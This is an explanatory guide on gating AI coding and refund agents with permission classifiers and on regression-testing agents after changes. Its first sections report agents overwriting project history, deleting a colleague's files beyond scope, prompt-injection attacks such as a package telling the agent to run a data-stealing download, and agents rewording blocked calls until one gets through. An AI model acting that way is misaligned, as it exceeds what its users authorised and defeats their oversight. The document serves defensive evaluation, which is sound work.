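In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a developer asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change, and the agent overwrites the project's history. The classifier identifies the command as destructive but treats the request to tidy up as permission. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

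*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that auto mode missed 81 percent of out-of-scope actions in a 128-scenario stress test, far above the 17 percent Anthropic reported. The rate was higher because the requests were deliberately unclear about what the agent could touch, and because more than a third of the agent's changes were file edits that the classifier doesn't check.

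In November 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of three products (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*). Claude Code's classifier missed 54 percent of the out-of-scope actions that reached it, Qwen Code's missed 80 percent and Codex's missed 93 percent. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of ticket numbers. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention this, and the classifier lets the agent delete a colleague's. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke only rules that appeared in neither the request nor anything the agent had read.

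A human approver who saw only the request wouldn't have known those rules either. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating what the agent could change, the classifiers missed only 8 to 26 percent of the same actions and blocked fewer valid ones. With that sentence, the agents no longer proposed any out-of-scope actions in 384 runs across all 128 tasks. The researchers took these sentences from the answer key, so people writing their own will probably leave some things out.

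The same paper shows that the classifiers aren't deterministic. Claude Code's classifier judged the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times under the original requests and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

### No successes in 720 attacks

Anthropic also commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios with harmful goals, such as leaking data, and ran each one 10 times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode, or against two other Claude models.

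If the 720 attempts were independent, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 0.4 percent on the success rate of such attacks. But runs of the same scenario probably aren't independent. If all 10 runs of each scenario end the same way, the test has only 72 independent results, and the limit rises to about 4 percent. The true limit is between the two, probably nearer to 4 percent.

It is also unclear how much auto mode contributed to the result. With permission checks bypassed, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models 0.09 percent of the time on average. At that rate, 720 attempts would produce less than one success even without auto mode's classifier. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex are more informative. Attacks succeeded 19 percent of the time with full access and 5.8 percent with automatic review, though automatic review also keeps the sandbox on.

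Neither limit applies to new kinds of attack. Less than three weeks after Anthropic published the result, an outside researcher, Rehberger, reported attacks on Opus 5 in auto mode that worked in three or four of every five runs, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. Willison's (2026) blog post about Anthropic's announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, describes another attack that a classifier might miss because the command looks like ordinary setup. A software package's instructions tell the agent to download model files before running the tests, but the download tool steals data. Willison agrees that the classifier is better than constant prompts but points out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands in the tester study got past it.

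Developers can strengthen a classifier against known attacks. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety, gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic changed its classifier in response. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen, the changed classifier caught about half of those it used to miss, but missed about 2 percent of those it used to catch.

OpenAI has also found ways to mislead its automated reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect such systems ever to provide deterministic guarantees. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

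### An approval procedure

Once the shop has forbidden the actions it can't tolerate, it can handle the remaining calls in these steps:

1. **Keep prompts rare.** The shop should settle as many calls as it can with fixed rules and a sandbox. If 5 refunds a day exceed $100 and each takes 33 seconds to check, a member of staff needs less than three minutes. Checking an email for each of the 1,000 daily requests would take more than nine hours, and nobody would still be reading by the afternoon.

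2. **State what the agent may do.** An approver needs to know that staff can refund faulty items but not unwanted ones, or that a cleanup covers only the developer's own files. Limits that must hold belong in a deny rule. Claude Code's classifier does respect a limit such as "don't deploy yet" in the conversation, but Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* warns that the limit can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space.

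3. **Review the plan before the steps.** In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent can explore a project but normally can't edit it until the user approves a plan. The shop could do the same for large jobs. If it recalls a lamp and owes 200 customers a refund, a manager can check the list of orders and the total once. The harness then compares each payment with the approved list, which ordinary code can do, and holds anything that doesn't match.

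4. **Keep people for actions that nobody can undo.** A classifier is a reasonable choice for actions that the shop can reverse, such as changing a draft or adding a note to an order. A person should approve large refunds and any message that contains another customer's data. The prompt should show the exact amount and recipient, the customer's own words, the shop's rule, and any earlier refunds on the order. The shop can also plant a fake bad request now and then to measure how many its staff catch, as Anthropic did with its testers. If no one answers a prompt, the harness should refuse the call.

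5. **Stop after repeated refusals.** An agent that keeps rewording a blocked call gives a fallible approver more chances to make a mistake. If a classifier missed 17 percent of bad calls independently each time, one of three attempts would get through 43 percent of the time, and one of 20 attempts 98 percent of the time. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total. Codex interrupts the agent after 3 refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews. When Claude Code runs with nobody there to answer, it refuses the call but lets the agent carry on working. The refund agent also runs unattended, so its harness should end the run after the third refusal and pass the customer to a member of staff.

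## Testing again after every change

The success rates the shop measured, for the agent and for whoever approves its refunds, apply only to the versions it tested. If a developer adds "Keep replies under 50 words" to the agent's instructions, the emails get shorter, but the agent may also stop reading the refund policy before it pays. The shop has to test again to find out, and to tell a real drop in quality from ordinary variation between runs.

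### Changes that call for a new test

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a frozen set of tests that runs automatically whenever a company changes its model, its prompts, the way it ranks search results, or much of the document collection it searches. An agent has more parts that can change:

| Change | Example | Possible effect on the refund agent |
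| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | The provider retires the pinned version | It formats tool calls differently |
| Prompt | A new limit on the length of replies | It skips steps as well as words |
| Tool | The order search returns 10 results instead of 50 | It misses older orders |
| Harness | Long conversations are now shortened | It forgets what the customer asked for |
| Permission rule | A new rule blocks some emails | It keeps retrying or gives up |
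| Serving system | The provider moves to other chips | Its text changes, occasionally for the worse |

Even a better model can break the code that depends on it. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual study of several Claude models on coding tasks, Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra metadata and Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python. A harness that expects plain Python would fail on both.

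The shop can't see every change its provider makes. In the same study, a database function passed all its tests with Sonnet 4, then failed one the next day, which the paper takes as a sign of an unannounced change. One failure could just as well be chance. To tell a change from chance, the shop needs repeated results from before and after the suspected change, so it should run a small set of tests every day, even when it has changed nothing itself.

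### Growing a regression suite

A regression suite is a set of tasks the agent should already be able to do. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures, which a company can find in its bug tracker and support queue. Small suites work early on because most changes to a new agent have large effects.

The regression suite also grows as the agent improves. Developers keep a separate set of harder tasks to measure progress, and they move each task to the regression suite once the agent masters it. The success rate on the regression suite should be close to 100 percent, so a drop means something broke.

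An agent that succeeds on a task 80 percent of the time has an 11 percent chance of succeeding 10 times out of 10, so a task can look mastered by luck. The agent's later failures would then look like a regression. The shop should run each graduating task again and use only the fresh results as its baseline.

Fixes can look successful for the same reason. After the wrong $55 refund, the shop adds the cracked-lamp request to its suite and a sentence about faulty items to the instructions. The agent passes, but it would have passed 98 times out of 100 without the new sentence. The shop needs about 150 runs without a failure to show that the failure rate is now below 2 percent. If the fix is in ordinary code, such as a cap in the refund tool, the shop can test it with a single replay of the recorded failure, using Chawla and Koul's method.

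An agent that refuses every refund would pass a suite made only of wrongly paid refunds. Anthropic had the same problem with web search, and had to test both questions that Claude should look up and questions it should answer from memory. The shop's suite also needs plenty of valid refunds.

Huo and colleagues point out that there is no accepted standard for when a test suite is large enough. The shop can at least check that its suite uses every tool and covers every clause of the refund policy.

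### Is 80 percent worse than 90?

Suppose the old version of the agent succeeded in 45 of 50 runs and the new one in 40 of 50. If the two versions were equally good, the new one would still do at least this much worse in about one comparison in ten, so the drop is only weak evidence that the change made the agent worse.

To plan a better test, the shop chooses how often it will accept a false alarm and how often it wants to catch a real fall. Statisticians call the second figure the test's power. The standard formula for the number of runs of each version is

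n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

where p is the old success rate and q the new one. For 5 percent false alarms z₁ is 1.645, and for 90 percent power z₂ is 1.282. A fall from 90 to 80 percent gives 8.56 × 0.25 / 0.01, or 215 runs of each version. Smaller falls take far more:

| Success rate, old → new | Runs of each version |
| --- | --- |
| 90% → 70% | 65 |
| 90% → 80% | 215 |
| 90% → 85% | 746 |
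| 98% → 97% | 4,171 |

To detect a 10-point fall on each of 50 tasks separately, the shop would need 21,500 runs, which would cost $107,500 to $322,500 at $5 to $15 a run. Reusing saved runs of the old version would halve the bill, but if the provider has changed its servers since then, the shop may blame its own change for a difference the servers caused.

*AgentAssay* estimates that the same check costs only $25,000 to $75,000 because it assumes about 100 runs per task, but its own formula gives 215. A hundred runs is about right only for testing one version against fixed rates.

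*AgentAssay* also reports a regression only if the observed fall is at least as large as the one the test was designed to find. This rule is meant to ignore trivial differences, but it greatly reduces the test's power. If the test is designed to find a fall of 10 points and the true fall is exactly 10, the observed fall will be below 10 about half the time, and the test will miss the regression. With 215 runs of each version, an observed fall of a little over 5 points is already good evidence of a regression.

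Most shops can compare overall success rates instead of judging every task separately. The refund shop can detect a 10-point fall in its overall rate by running 215 different requests once with each version. Those 430 runs cost about $13 at 3 cents each, or $2,150 to $6,450 at $5 to $15 each.

### Giving both versions the same requests

The formula treats the two sets of runs as unrelated. If both versions handle the same requests, the shop can compare them request by request, which usually takes fewer runs. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend this paired comparison for checking whether a compressed or faster version of a model has lost accuracy.

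Suppose the shop gives 300 requests to each version:

| | New version succeeds | New version fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old version succeeds | 249 | 21 |
| Old version fails | 9 | 21 |

The success rate fell from 90 to 86 percent. If the two sets of results are treated as unrelated samples, a fall this large would happen by chance about 7 percent of the time, so it isn't statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

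But the versions disagree on only 30 requests, and the other 270 don't help determine which is better. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of 21 or more going against the new version would be 2.1 percent, so the shop should investigate. This is a one-sided form of a test that the statistician McNemar published in 1947. With it, Kübler and colleagues could detect drops in accuracy as small as 0.3 percent on large benchmarks.

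Pairing helps most when some requests are much harder than others. If every request had the same 90 percent chance of success, two identical versions would get different results on 18 percent of requests, and pairing would not help.

Kübler and colleagues also recommend removing tasks whose results are unlikely to change, since running them costs money but adds no information. They cut one benchmark almost in half this way. That makes sense when testing a compressed copy of the same model, where the results most likely to change are those on borderline questions. It would be a mistake to do the same with the refund agent's regression suite. That suite consists largely of tasks the agent always passes, and a badly worded instruction can make it fail them.

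### Stopping when the evidence is clear

Wald's sequential test can save about half the runs when the shop tests one version against fixed rates. In the earlier example, with an acceptable rate of 90 percent and an unacceptable rate of 80, the score starts at zero and follows these rules:

- Each success lowers the score by 0.118, the natural logarithm of 0.9/0.8.
- Each failure raises it by 0.693, the logarithm of 0.2/0.1.
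- The agent passes if the score reaches −2.25 and fails if it reaches 2.89.

Twenty successes in a row are enough to pass, and five failures in a row are enough to fail. One failure cancels out about six successes.

At an average of about 54 runs per task, testing 50 tasks takes 2,700 runs, or $13,500 to $40,500. (*AgentAssay* reports averages of 52 and 34 for the two rates, but its formulas give about 54 for both.) The test takes the most runs, about 80 on average, when the true rate is around 85 percent. The shop should set a maximum number of runs in advance and treat a test that reaches it as inconclusive.

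The sequential test assumes that the shop already knows the old version's success rate, so these figures can't replace the comparison that took 215 runs of each version. If the old version's true rate was 85 percent instead of 90, an unchanged agent could easily fail the test.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes Bayesian rules for ending a test. They update an estimate of the success rate after each run and allow testing to stop once the estimate is precise enough for its purpose. The paper warns that a model that changes during the test can invalidate the result. Wald's test has the same weakness. If the provider updates its servers after run 30, the final score combines results from two different agents.

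### Fifty chances of a false alarm

If the shop tests each of 50 tasks separately, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm on each, an unchanged agent will set off at least one alarm 92 percent of the time (1 − 0.95^50). Developers would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

*AgentAssay* uses Holm's correction, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5 percent. Each test produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least this bad if nothing has changed. The shop then works through the p-values from the smallest up:

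1. It compares the smallest with 0.05/50, or 0.001. If the p-value is 0.0004, that task has regressed.
2. It compares the next with 0.05/49, or about 0.00102. A p-value of 0.00101 also counts.
3. It compares the third with 0.05/48, or about 0.00104. If this one is 0.004, the shop stops and reports no more regressions.

The stricter limits require more runs. At a limit of 0.001, each version needs about 478 runs instead of 215 to keep 90 percent power. The shop should therefore avoid running 50 separate tests.

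A single overall test has the opposite weakness, because it can miss a large drop in a small group of requests. If orders with more than ten items make up 5 percent of requests and the agent's success rate on them falls from 98 to 60 percent, the overall rate falls by only 1.9 points. *CASPER* (2026) tries to find a middle level automatically by dividing tasks into "slices", groups of related tasks on which the model does uniformly well or badly. The shop could choose five groups by hand, such as large orders and late requests, and test each along with the overall rate.

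### Comparing how the agent works

A change can alter what an agent does without altering its success rate. The refund agent might stop reading the policy and still get most refunds right until the policy changes. *AgentAssay* tries to detect such shifts in behavior by turning the record of each run into a "fingerprint" of 14 numbers, including how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took and how long its answer was. A statistical test then compares the average fingerprints of two versions of the agent.

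The paper's 7,605 runs used five models on online shopping, customer support and coding tasks. In a comparison using four of the models, fingerprints detected changes 86 percent of the time, while pass/fail tests detected none.

That result is much weaker than it sounds. Nobody had put a fault into any of the agents, and every run passed, so the pass/fail tests correctly showed no fall in the success rate. The paper doesn't show that the differences between fingerprints were harmful. It also gives the detection rate as 79 percent in one place and 86 percent in another. The sequential test stopped after 22 runs every time because it always needs the same number of runs to pass when there are no failures.

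The paper also claims that one version of its method costs nothing, because it analyzes saved records instead of running the agent. But old records can't show what a new version of the agent will do, and the paper acknowledges elsewhere that testing for regressions requires new runs. Its only author says experiments with deliberate faults are in preparation. Most of the models averaged fewer than 150 tokens per run, so the tasks were far simpler than most agents' work.

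Comparing records is still worthwhile because it takes almost no extra work once the runs exist. But a fingerprint can change because a new model is better and takes fewer steps, so a change is a good reason for a developer to read some of the records but not to block a release.

### From a code change to a full release

The refund shop could arrange its tests so that the cheapest run most often:

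| When | What the shop runs | What stops the release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every commit (a saved change to the code) | Checks of the sandbox, caps and permission rules, and replays of old failures | Any failure |
| Every change to the agent, and once a day | 50 regression tasks, once each | Four or more failures |
| Before a release | 300 or more requests with the old and new versions | A significant fall, overall or in one group |
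| After a release | The new version on 5% of requests, then 25%, then all | Worse results than the old version |

The checks on every commit don't call the model, so they are quick and cheap.

The 50 regression tasks do use the model, so one failure isn't enough to stop work. If the limit is four failures, an agent that normally succeeds on 98 percent of the tasks will reach it only about 2 percent of the time. This limit will catch 99 out of 100 falls to 80 percent and three out of four falls to 90 percent, but only one in four falls to 95 percent, so the suite is mainly useful for detecting breakage. *AgentAssay* recommends at most 30 runs per task for routine checks and describes this as adequate for detecting falls of 15 percentage points. By its formula, though, comparing 30 runs of each version would catch a fall from 90 to 75 percent slightly less than half the time.

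A company with a large test suite can use part of it for routine testing. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) examines an agent at Meta that answers employees' questions about data. The agent's full test has 519 questions and takes about three hours, and Meta ran it 574 times in 52 days. The researchers sorted the questions by difficulty and took some from every level. With 100 questions chosen this way, the estimated score differed from the full score by 2.65 points on average, compared with 2.94 points for 100 random questions. With 200 questions chosen this way, the average difference was 1.40 points.

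A more complicated method, which chooses each question based on the answers so far, reduced the error to 1.03 points with 200 questions, but Meta's team uses the fixed set because it is simpler. With 200 random questions the error was 1.79 points, so a team without hundreds of past results can choose questions at random if it accepts a less accurate estimate. She and Lin also tried reusing old results for questions whose answers rarely change. That was less accurate, and it is a bad idea for regression testing because the test can't detect a new failure in a task it doesn't rerun.

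Before a release, the shop should run the whole system in a copy of its live environment, with the same tools and settings. *AgentAssay*'s release rule has three outcomes: release the new version, block it, or send the decision to a person when the results are inconclusive.

### Gradual rollout and rollback

At 5 percent of traffic, the new version handles 50 requests a day while the old one handles 950. Because both run on the same days, a sale or a late delivery truck affects them equally. The shop can also limit the damage by giving the new version a smaller daily refund cap, such as $200.

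A small rollout quickly reveals only large faults. If complaints rise from 1 to 3 percent of requests, detecting the increase takes about 835 requests to the new version, or 17 days at 50 requests a day. A version that crashes on every tenth request would be obvious on the first day, after about five crashes.

Rolling back means returning to the old version. To do this quickly, the shop should save the model's name, the instructions, the tools, the harness and the permission rules together as one numbered version, and practice switching back in advance. A rollback doesn't recover money or unsend emails, so the shop also needs a list of the orders the faulty version handled. The shop can't roll back to a model that the provider has retired.

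### Watching the live agent

Customers won't report every mistake. Someone who receives $55 instead of $40 has little reason to complain. Anthropic notes that user feedback is sparse and leans toward severe problems, while people monitoring a live system usually have no correct answer to compare its output against.

The shop can avoid this problem by having an employee grade 20 randomly chosen conversations a day. If 2 percent contain a mistake, the employee will find about 12 a month. The sample is too small to reveal a slight decline, but it includes the mistakes that please customers.

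Software can monitor the rest, and Huo and colleagues recommend alerts for unusual sequences of tool calls and for steps that fail repeatedly. For the refund agent, useful counts include refunds of a whole order when the customer mentioned only one item, calls that the permission rules blocked, and requests passed to staff. When a customer reports a problem, the shop should save the full record of that run and turn it into a regression task.

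### Three server faults in 2025

Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of regressions that its own tests failed to catch. *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers August and September 2025, when faults in the systems that run Claude made some of its answers worse, even though the model hadn't changed.

The first fault began on August 5, when the system started sending 0.8 percent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for very long inputs. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed its traffic greatly increased that share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so some people had a very bad experience while others noticed nothing.

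A conventional test suite was very unlikely to catch the early version of this fault. If an agent normally succeeds 90 percent of the time but fails on every misrouted request, misrouting 0.8 percent of requests lowers its success rate from 90 to 89.3 percent. Detecting that drop by comparing two sets of runs would take about 31,000 runs in each set.

On August 25, Anthropic introduced a faulty setting that sometimes made unlikely tokens probable, so a reply in English could contain a Thai word. Around the same time, it deployed a change to the software that selects tokens, which exposed an older fault in the compiler that prepares code for Google's TPU chips. For some batch sizes, the software could lose the most probable token, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this fault, but Anthropic removed the workaround,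 believing it had solved the underlying problem.

Neither Anthropic's benchmarks nor its trial releases to small groups revealed the three faults. Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so the final scores barely moved. Anthropic also admits relying too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and the faults looked like random variation because they caused different symptoms on different systems.

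After fixing the faults, Anthropic developed tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use. It also added a check for unexpected characters, which is a good model for other companies because ordinary code can detect a Thai word in an English reply without thousands of graded runs.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

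The faults in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* came from changes to the product around the model. Anthropic made three changes in March and April 2026, and each got through its tests for a different reason:

| Change | In effect | Why testing didn't stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less reasoning by default, to shorten long waits | March 4 to April 7 | Tests showed slightly worse results, and Anthropic accepted them |
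| Deleting old reasoning when a user returned after more than an hour | March 26 to April 10 | A bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle |
| An instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and usually 100 at the end | April 16 to April 20 | The original tests showed no fall |

Testing worked in the first case, but Anthropic misjudged what its users wanted. They preferred better answers to faster ones, so Anthropic restored the higher setting.

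The second change was supposed to delete old reasoning once, but it did so on every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude kept working without access to its earlier reasons for what it was doing. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, tests of the whole product and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments, one of which ran only inside the company, made it harder to reproduce. Starting every test run in a clean environment, which is otherwise good practice, leaves out sessions that someone left open over lunch. The shop should add a few such cases, for example by moving its fake clock forward two hours mid-conversation.

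The word limit had gone through several weeks of testing. One test showed a 3 percent drop only when Anthropic used a broader set of tests and removed lines from the instructions one at a time. If that means a fall from 90 to 87 percent, detecting it takes about 1,930 runs of each version by the standard formula, so it's not surprising that a narrower set of tests missed it.

Anthropic now says it will run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, the model's standing instructions. It also says it will keep testing the effect of individual lines, and that more of its staff will use the same version as the public. For changes that might reduce quality, it promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before it reaches everyone.

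Users had noticed the decline before Anthropic could reproduce it. In an audit described by InfoQ (2026), Stella Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all her claims, but the symptoms match closely. Her evidence came from session records, the same kind of data the refund shop's harness already logs.
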